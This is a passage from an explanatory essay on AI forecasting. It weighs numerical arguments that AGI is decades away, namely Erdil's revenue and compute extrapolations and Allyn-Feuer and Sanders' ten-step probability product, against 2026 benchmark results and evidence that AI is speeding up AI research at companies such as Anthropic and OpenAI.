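On the hardest setting, however, the best model won only 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Models may also have seen a lot of text about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so the researchers tested models on the sequel, released in 2026. On its hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games, while top players win about 95%. So the models can plan in a game they know less about, but still much worse than expert players.

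Fable 5.2's operating system is stronger evidence of hierarchical planning, though programmers have written extensively about how to build such systems. A model would have fewer examples to follow if it had to plan how to enter an unfamiliar market.

### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. Hassabis describes models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world". A model with no record of its earlier work starts each job without anything it learned on previous ones.

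Further training can destroy what a network has already learned. Suppose a network has two parameters, both equal to 5, and one skill works as long as they add up to 10. A new skill needs the first parameter to be 8. Training on the new skill alone raises the first parameter to 8 and leaves the second at 5, so they add up to 13 and the old skill stops working. Values of 8 and 2 would support both skills, but nothing in the new examples lowers the second parameter. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989.

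Developers can avoid much of the forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones. They can do this when they train a new version for everybody, but doing it every evening for every customer would be expensive. They would also have to stop the model from learning bad habits from its users. In January 2026 Hassabis said continual learning "has not been cracked yet".

Written records are a partial substitute. A model can read the history of a job before continuing it, and can learn from that text without any change to its parameters. However, a standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A record of 240 working days needs about 57,600 times as many comparisons as a record of one day. Engineers have methods that need less computation, and they can also have the model keep summaries or search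 through old notes. Hassabis wants AI to store only the important things, as he says the brain does, but nobody can be sure in advance which details will matter months later.

### A test that fell in eight months

Some of the best evidence about memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test. An AI plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it takes. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

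OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the testing software discarded the model's private reasoning and cut off the oldest part of a long history. When the company kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, the score tripled. So the model had learned poorly partly because it lost access to its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company's official scores so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now sometimes reports two scores, one from its standard setup and one from an adapted setup. The standard setup lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted setup also lets it use its developer's tools for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories.

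| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Better memory management raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points. But most of the improvement since March also appears in the standard setup, so the models themselves have become much better at the games. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

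Scores on the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, also rose quickly. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%. Less than a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

In March 2026, one could reasonably have listed learning in unfamiliar surroundings as a basic weakness of current methods, but by November that would have looked wrong. Still, success in the games is weak evidence about learning over months, because they are small worlds in which a player soon sees the effects of each action. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on the games in the same month that it scored 65% on Epoch AI's office tasks.

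### More training or a new idea?

Further training should remove an obstacle more easily if models already succeed sometimes and a computer can score their attempts with little compute. With eight attempts per question, as in the earlier example, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has at least one success to learn from on about 8% of questions, while a model that never succeeds has none.

By this reasoning, consistency should keep improving, because leading models already succeed in every family of easy questions at least sometimes. Perception should improve too, though perhaps more slowly, since longer reasoning helps it so little. Judgement will be harder to train until developers find better ways to score it. Continual learning needs a change in the system itself, because training a model before release can't make its parameters change afterwards. The change could be as simple as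 a better system of notes, or could require a new way of training networks.

The rule would have been a poor guide to ARC-AGI-3 in March, when scores were close to zero and a missing idea looked likely. Scores were that low partly because the scoring gives little credit for finishing a game clumsily, so a model could have some of the ability and still score almost nothing. Outsiders still can't easily tell what fixed the problem. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and to investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making models do what people intend), which could include both new ideas and more training.

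An ability that seems to need a new idea may often be one that existing methods could reach, but only with an impractical amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM could match a transformer if it had enough extra computation, so the transformer's benefit was that it reached the same performance with much less. Forecasters should therefore look at how fast performance improves as developers use more computation, as well as at whether a model can do the task today.

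Another clue is how long a problem has gone unsolved despite serious attempts. By that measure, continual learning is the best candidate for a long-lasting obstacle, since catastrophic forgetting has been known for 37 years. But for most of that time researchers had tiny networks and little money, and few products depended on a solution. Companies have also avoided much of the problem by releasing new models every few months and giving the models notes to read.

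The seriousness of the obstacle now depends on whether notes can replace experience in a long job. Epoch AI's study can't show this, because each model had only one attempt at each task. A better experiment would keep an AI in the same job for six months, with feedback from colleagues, and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

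## How do the numerical cases for decades work, and do they hold up?

Two detailed forecasts used numbers to estimate how long the abilities AI lacks will take to build, and both put their target decades away. Ege Erdil extrapolated spending on AI and compared the world's computing power with that of its human brains. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that had to go right and multiplied their probabilities.

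### Twenty trillion dollars

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected AI to automate all remote work in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would take no more than ten. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu's estimate was about a fifth shorter. In a conversation Epoch AI published in March 2025, Erdil accepted that his timelines were about three times as long as those of another colleague, Matthew Barnett.

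People who expect AGI soon often point to how fast AI has improved. Erdil replies that they are extrapolating a trend and should say which one. He knew of no benchmark that measured how much remote work AI could do. The share of American income that goes to workers was changing so slowly that extrapolating it would put AGI a century or more away. He chose to extrapolate Nvidia's revenue, because the company publishes it every quarter and sells chips to both AI developers and big technology companies.

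Erdil also needed an endpoint, for which he used the total yearly pay for jobs that people can do from home. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, around 2032. But since early 2023 the company had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic.

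Erdil's middle forecast falls between constant percentage growth and growth by a fixed amount each year. When revenue grows by a fixed amount, its percentage growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. In Erdil's forecast, the rate falls by only about 30% with each doubling. His precedent was the internet, where companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom crash, growth slowed about tenfold, and revenue has since doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation.

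### The same sums with 2026 revenue

Nvidia's growth has since sped up. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62% on the year before. A year later, quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company added about $22 billion of annualised revenue per quarter in the year to October 2025, close to Erdil's linear trend, and $59 billion per quarter in the following year.

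Erdil's middle forecast is easy to recalculate. Let *r* be the current growth rate, in doublings per year, and *n* the number of doublings still needed. After *x* more doublings the growth rate is *r* × 0.7^*x*, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Adding up the time for all of them gives:

*T* = (0.7^(−*n*) − 1) / (0.357 × *r*)

where 0.357 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.7. In October 2026 Nvidia's annualised revenue was $463 billion. Reaching $20 trillion takes 5.4 more doublings, and revenue was doubling 1.02 times a year, so *T* is about 16 years. The table repeats the calculation with the figures of a year earlier.

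| Assumption about growth | Date using October 2025 figures | Date using October 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Never slows | 2035 | 2032 |
| Slows by 30% per doubling | 2061 | 2043 |
| Same dollar increase every year | about 2250 | about 2110 |

One good year for Nvidia moved the median date 18 years closer, and a bad year could move it back, so the estimate is too unstable to support a precise median. One can say only that 18 months after Erdil wrote, revenue was on or slightly ahead of the constant-growth path, and the slowdown he expected had not begun. Nvidia was also preparing for more growth. Tom's Hardware reported that by October 2026 the company had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Those commitments reflect the demand Nvidia expects, and that expectation may be wrong, as it was for many companies that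 expected the internet boom to continue in 1999.

Erdil says the exact figure of 30% doesn't matter, because any slowdown would lead to a forecast of multiple decades. That claim is too strong, because if growth slows by 10% per doubling instead of 30%, the 2026 figures give a date around the end of 2033.

The $20 trillion threshold is questionable too. It equates what AI companies pay for chips with what employers pay for work. If AI did all remote work for a quarter of the wages, and employers bought no more of it than they do now, $5 trillion would be enough. Even with growth slowing by 30% per doubling, Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in 2033. Total spending on AI chips would reach it sooner, because other companies make them too. On the other hand, employers might buy much more work if it were cheap, and AI companies can spend heavily on chips before anyone knows whether they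 will do useful work.

More direct measures of AI's ability to do remote work now exist, and they show that it is still far from being able to do all of it. In April 2026, AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen since then, but AI still fails at most of its projects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a smaller test from February 2026, in which an employee tried AI on parts of their own job. Claude Code was asked to reproduce an interactive website for an economic model, and it built one that worked but had many factual errors and missing parts. The employee gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

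### Why the last tasks might cost the most

Erdil expects AI workers to be expensive at first because of Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others observed that programmers could make computers good at things adults find difficult, such as playing draughts, but struggled to give them the sight and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that animals' ability to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are still bad at it. A machine can therefore beat people at arithmetic without being very good by any absolute standard.

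Erdil applies this to costs. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. AI's advantage shrinks as its tasks get closer to what brains evolved to do. Reasoning models and agents already generate a lot of hidden text for every action, so they need far more computation than a chatbot that answers immediately.

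He also calculated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) or equivalent. That is close to the world's average income per person, and it hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved enormously. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because competition pushes prices towards the cost of running the chips, so customers may be getting much more for their money even if revenue per chip stays flat.

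The pattern Erdil described was still visible in 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 needed a great many copies of itself to build its operating system. But such high costs fall quickly. If AI could first do a job at 100 times a person's wage, it would match that wage in about 20 months, even at MIRI's lowest estimate of how fast the cost of an existing ability falls, 16-fold a year. Moravec's paradox could therefore delay AI's widespread use by a year or two after it can do the work, but a delay of decades would require costs to stop falling.

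### A chip for every brain

Erdil's other calculation assumes that AI workers will at first need at least as much computation as the people they replace. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains would do about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could do only about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of four million people.

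If chips keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 2045. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ a second, which is ten times as many as all human brains combined. Erdil thinks it reasonable to expect AI's work to become more important to the economy than people's at that point, since nobody knows whether AI software will be more or less efficient than a brain.

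If a dollar keeps buying 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before, the tenfold margin adds about seven years. Without it, $10 trillion a year would buy enough computation to match all human brains around 2038.

He also compares chips with the brains of all people, although most people, including children and farmers, don't do remote work. If a billion people did remote work for 40 hours a week, AI would need about 2.4 × 10²³ operations a second to replace them, given that chips can run for all 168 hours. That is 60 times the capacity of Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have done, it would reach the required level in about four and a half years, in 2029.

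So if Erdil's figure for the brain is right, computing power is a weak reason to expect that AI won't automate remote work until 2045. Automation may still not happen in 2029, because companies also need chips for training and software that can do the jobs.

### From 2045 to 2040

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has since moved his forecast closer. He discussed timelines with Kokotajlo in a November 2026 podcast, and his median for "full automation" is now 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If "full automation" also covers physical work, his forecast has changed more than the five-year shift suggests.

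Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's forecast is therefore very spread out, with a fifth of the probability in the next two years or so and half after 2040. Much of the gap comes from their different views on a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms with little growth in the stock of chips. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

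Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked leading forecasters' published dates and found that everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. Several of the same people had switched to later dates during 2025, so the direction may change again.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

The other case, made by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gives a much more extreme probability of 0.4%. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Neither was hostile to AI. Sanders worked at OpenAI, Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and both thought transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

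"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and is already in use on a large scale. The paper divides the path to this outcome into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| **Technical** | |
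| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Engineers build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and power | 46% |
| *All five technical steps* | *1.1%* |
| **Political and social** | |
| Regulation doesn't delay it too long | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
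| Wars don't delay it too long | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| *All five political and social steps* | *38%* |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Politics and disasters lower the estimate by a factor of less than three. Nearly all of the pessimism is technical.

Much of the low estimate also comes from the definition of AGI. AI that can do every cognitive task, at any price, requires roughly the first two steps, and by these numbers the chance of both is 24%. Adding the cost limit of $25 an hour reduces that to 4%. The 0.4% figure for AGI by 2043 therefore uses a much stricter definition than the ability to do every cognitive task.

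For the first step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders look at problems that seem far easier than AGI. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, but after a decade of work they couldn't get a simulated one to crawl or eat. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Six years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Driverless cars were also behind schedule. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that AI's algorithms were missing something fundamental, though they still thought researchers would probably find it in time.

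The second step is about learning from experience. People learn skilled jobs over 20 or 30 years, largely through trial and error. An apprentice chef, human or artificial, has to taste one soufflé before improving the next, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the baking time. If AGI had to learn this way, a system invented in the 2030s wouldn't finish learning by 2043. Researchers could avoid this with simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and pool their experience. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought these methods would probably not work quickly enough across the whole economy.

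### The expensive brain

The third step lowers the overall probability the most, and it depends on how much computation a brain does. The common estimate, which Erdil uses, is 10¹⁵ operations a second. It is based on about 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), each firing about once a second, with one operation per firing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply this by about 1,000, because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron, and by another 100, because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, they argue, is computing even when it doesn't fire. This gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second.

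An H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and they assumed it costs $2.50 an hour. A machine equivalent to a brain would then need at least 100,000 H100s and cost at least $250,000 an hour. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times cheaper to use in 15 years, so most of the remaining saving would have to come from AI that needs much less computation than a brain. Even allowing for that possibility, they estimated only a 16% chance that costs would fall far enough.

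With Erdil's figure for the brain, one H100 would be enough, and it would cost a tenth of the $25 limit. So the two best-known numerical cases for a delay of decades disagree by a factor of at least 100,000 about one of their most important inputs. If Erdil is right, chips on sale in 2023 were already cheap enough for the third step, given software as efficient as a brain. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right, Erdil's target of matching all human brains requires at least 100,000 times as much computing power as he thought.

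The higher figure is hard to reconcile with what AI already does. It implies that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were together equivalent to 4 to 40 human brains, yet those chips were running many of the world's chatbots, which translated, wrote code and answered questions for the public. Copying every detail of a neuron may also take far more computation than doing the neuron's useful work, just as simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more than adding two numbers. AI in 2024 couldn't do everything a person can, so this doesn't prove the figure wrong, but it makes 16% look too low.

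### Two ways a long product can mislead

Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance, the product is under 3%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low, and they discussed two ways such an estimate could go wrong.

Leaving out alternative routes can make the estimated probability of AGI too low. If researchers have two independent ways past an obstacle, and each has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. The paper's defence is that its steps are generic. For example, it doesn't assume any particular algorithm, and its only firm assumption about the route is that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips.

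Critics replied that success at one step can make up for failure at another, even if each step is generic. For example, better algorithms can reduce the number of chips AGI needs, and better software can compensate for clumsier robots. The steps are then a bit like an exam with five papers, which students pass if their total score is above average. If results on the papers are independent, about half of students will pass, but only about 3% will be above average on every paper. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as the estimate does, is like requiring an above-average score on every paper.

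The first and third steps may also count the same difficulty twice, since extra computation can sometimes make up for an inferior algorithm, as it did for the LSTM. Not having the algorithm and having one that is too expensive can therefore be the same problem.

The other mistake is to use probabilities that aren't truly conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose AI research has an even chance of going quickly, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying 50% by itself ten times gives 0.1%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance of all ten succeeding is about 17% (half of 0.9¹⁰). If the first step succeeds, research is probably going quickly, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second also succeeds, the chance of the third rises to 89%.

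Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. In their 46% figure for chips and power, they assume that the world builds factories and power stations much faster than it does today. Without that assumption, the figure would be substantially lower. They also argue that some risks increase as AGI approaches. For instance, a country that feared losing its economic and military power to a rival's AGI might start a war. Critics can therefore argue only that the adjustments were too small.

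If researchers had already invented AGI's algorithms, found a way to teach it quickly and made it cheap to run, investors would have an enormous incentive to build chip factories, and the AGI could help design them. A 54% chance of failing at that point seems high. The list also has a row for wars that delay AGI but none for wars that speed it up, as the Second World War sped up work on nuclear fission.

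### What happens with other numbers

The paper invites readers to enter their own probabilities and predicts that they will struggle to get above 10%. The middle column below has values that a more optimistic reader could have chosen in 2023. The right-hand column has values that seem plausible, though still generous, given events up to late 2026. Both sets are illustrative.

| Technical step | Original | More generous | Generous, as of 2026 |
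|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Running cost under $25 an hour | 16% | 50% | 85% |
| Robots | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 65% | 80% |
| **All five** | **1.1%** | **14%** | **49%** |
| **With the original 38% for politics and disasters** | **0.4%** | **5%** | **19%** |

Raising only the probability of the running-cost step from 16% to 90% lifts the final estimate from 0.4% to 2.2%. But moderate changes to all five technical steps multiply the estimate by more than ten, and larger changes multiply it by almost fifty. The estimate is therefore much less certain than its decimal place suggests, and the list of steps is more useful than the estimate obtained by multiplying their probabilities.

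The case for higher values is strongest for the first two steps. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described GPT-4 as woefully unreliable. By late 2026 models were far more reliable on new, easy questions and were solving problems in mathematics and physics that no person had solved. Waymo was selling driverless rides in several cities, which their paper had said would not be surprising. Models had learned law, programming and much else from text and practice problems in months of training, without 20 years of sequential experience.

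The soufflé problem remains for work whose results come slowly. Nobody has shown that an AI can learn to run a company or manage a long building project without years of feedback from real companies or projects. This problem is close to that of continual learning, and it's the main reason not to give the second step a probability of 99%.

Chips have also improved faster than the paper predicted. It extrapolated growth of about 27% a year in the computation that a dollar buys, or 38-fold in 15 years. Epoch AI's figures on training costs suggest about 40% a year since 2020, which would be about 156-fold over 15 years. The paper's forecast for energy efficiency was especially pessimistic because transistors are approaching physical limits. But Nvidia reported in 2025 that its Blackwell chips did ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation on a benchmark for running AI models.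 Nvidia chose the comparison, and much of the gain probably came from system design and software, but customers save the same electricity whatever the source of the gain.

The paper's step on robots is harder to judge. AI had become much better at controlling robots by 2026, but the step also requires companies to manufacture cheap, durable robots in huge numbers. Leaving this step out, which makes sense if the question is about cognitive work, raises the 49% in the right-hand column to 58%.

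A 49% probability leaves about an even chance that the technical steps won't be finished by 2043. A forecaster can therefore reject the 0.4% estimate and still think a wait of more than 17 years is quite likely, particularly for a target that includes physical work and large-scale use.

### An eleventh step

Neither case depends on an unforeseen obstacle. Erdil's estimate of decades rests on the cost of AI labour, the supply of computing power and the tendency of booms to slow down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name every step in theirs. If an unforeseen problem did arise, it would add to the delay. In a product of probabilities, the chance of avoiding such a problem would be an eleventh factor, and a value of 80% would reduce the 49% to about 40%.

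Some of that allowance may already be in these estimates, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said it wasn't clear what the missing algorithm was, or even whether it was a single thing, so part of their 40% chance of failure covers a problem they couldn't describe. Erdil assumes that growth slows by 30% per doubling whatever the cause, and a technical surprise could be one cause. A forecaster who starts from either estimate and then adds the full risk of an unforeseen obstacle would count some of the delay twice.

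## Could AI systems remove the obstacles themselves?

AI already does some AI research, and an obstacle that would take human researchers thirty years to overcome might take far less time if AI did most of the work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months. Estimates of a long delay mostly assume that people will have to solve the problems themselves. The possibility of automated research is the best reply to people who expect a delay of decades, because it applies even if nobody knows what the obstacle will be.

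### How a faster part speeds up the whole

Suppose writing code takes half the time needed to overcome an obstacle. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the total is 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 55%, of the original time. An obstacle that would have taken thirty years to overcome then takes 16.5. Even if the coding took no time, the rest of the work would still take 15 years.

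In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For a thirty-year obstacle, that gives:

| Share of the work that speeds up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 99% | 3.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

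So a thirty-year obstacle shrinks to a few years only if AI speeds up nearly all of the work.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, but in practice they do more of the tasks that have become quicker to do. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, studied what this means for Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and had spent half their time on each, even instant coding could only have doubled their code output, because they would have had only twice as much time for the other work.

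Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model, Cobb–Douglas, in which extra code keeps helping, but by less and less. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI multiplies code output by *M*, each researcher becomes *M*^β times as productive. For example, if coding took half their time and code output rises eightfold, each researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive.

Some of the extra code may be padding. A rough estimate from an earlier METR experiment is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If so, useful output rose only 4.4-fold, and researchers became about twice as productive. Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's central estimate is that they became about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree.

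Progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers become 2.8 times as productive and get no extra computing power, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to become 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast.

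The speed-up could also grow while researchers are working on the obstacle. An obstacle that would take 30 years at today's pace would take 15 years if research went twice as fast from now on. If research started at twice today's pace and its speed then doubled every three years, the obstacle would take about six and a half years.

### Better algorithms that find better algorithms

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a software-only singularity, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without waiting for new chip factories. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms.

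Whether this speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, and the first doubling takes eight months. If each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes six months and the third takes four and a half. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take only 32 months in total. Growth that would reach infinity on a particular date is called hyperbolic, and something has to stop it before then.

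If each doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, successive doublings take 8, 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last.

A shortage of computing power makes a runaway less likely. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the labour without adding chips makes research only 1.46 times as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it would then take slightly longer, so the first example would slow down instead of running away. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would make a runaway more likely. Nobody knows these numbers accurately, and small changes in them can turn a runaway into a slowdown.

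### Harder ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion haven't justified the extreme growth they predict. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, but he doesn't say that fast growth is impossible.

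One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold over that time.

The chip example also supports the other side. Companies kept up the pace for more than forty years by putting more people and money into research, and an eighteenfold increase over 43 years is only about 7% a year. The supply of AI labour can grow much faster. In OpenAI's November figures, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of AI agents per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But research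 at OpenAI obviously didn't become 11 times as fast, so the extra agents must have contributed much less than the first ones.

Thorstad also warns that fast growth often levels off. In 1960 researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect friction to bend such curves into an S shape well before they reach infinity, but say nobody knows when that would happen to AI research.

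Thorstad's argument is a good one against his target, the assumption that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent than people, but it is weaker against the claim that AI could remove an obstacle to AGI. An obstacle that would take thirty years to overcome would take six if AI made research five times as fast, even if AI then stopped improving. Growth can be substantial long before it levels off, as it was when world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

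### Scarce experiments and the rest of a researcher's job

Erdil thinks a lack of data and of computing power for experiments would stop a software-only singularity. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips, most of them would be waiting to test their ideas. He adds that many of the most important improvements in algorithms seem to work only at large scale, much as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer.

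He also thinks people underestimate how much messier a researcher's job is than writing code and thinking about results. If research takes much the same abilities as other office work, AI won't be able to automate it long before it can automate remote work in general. Automated research would then arrive too late to help with the obstacles to automating everything else.

Erdil admits that his arguments aren't very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade after April 2025, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. He puts the chance at about 50% if his objections are wrong, which suggests he gave them roughly a 20% chance of being wrong.

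He finds a broader economic explosion more plausible, in which AI also speeds up chip production, data collection and everything else that AI needs. But this explosion would begin only after AI had automated much of the economy, so it couldn't remove the obstacles to that automation.

The reply to his point about the job is that AI can speed up research without replacing researchers. The reply on computing power is that experiments haven't slowed progress much so far, and the best evidence for that comes from Anthropic.

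### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff members. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

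The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop described above.)

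Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

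The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff in informal polls said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. If the figure were true, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would be almost four times as fast even without extra computing power, about double METR's estimate. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier claim by Anthropic, Greenblatt explains that for a fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

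OpenAI's staff value their AI agents more modestly. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. OpenAI reports that the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much would slow research by about 15% or 25%, which implies that the agents make it only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. But the questions were hypothetical, and some people may have assumed they could still use older agents.

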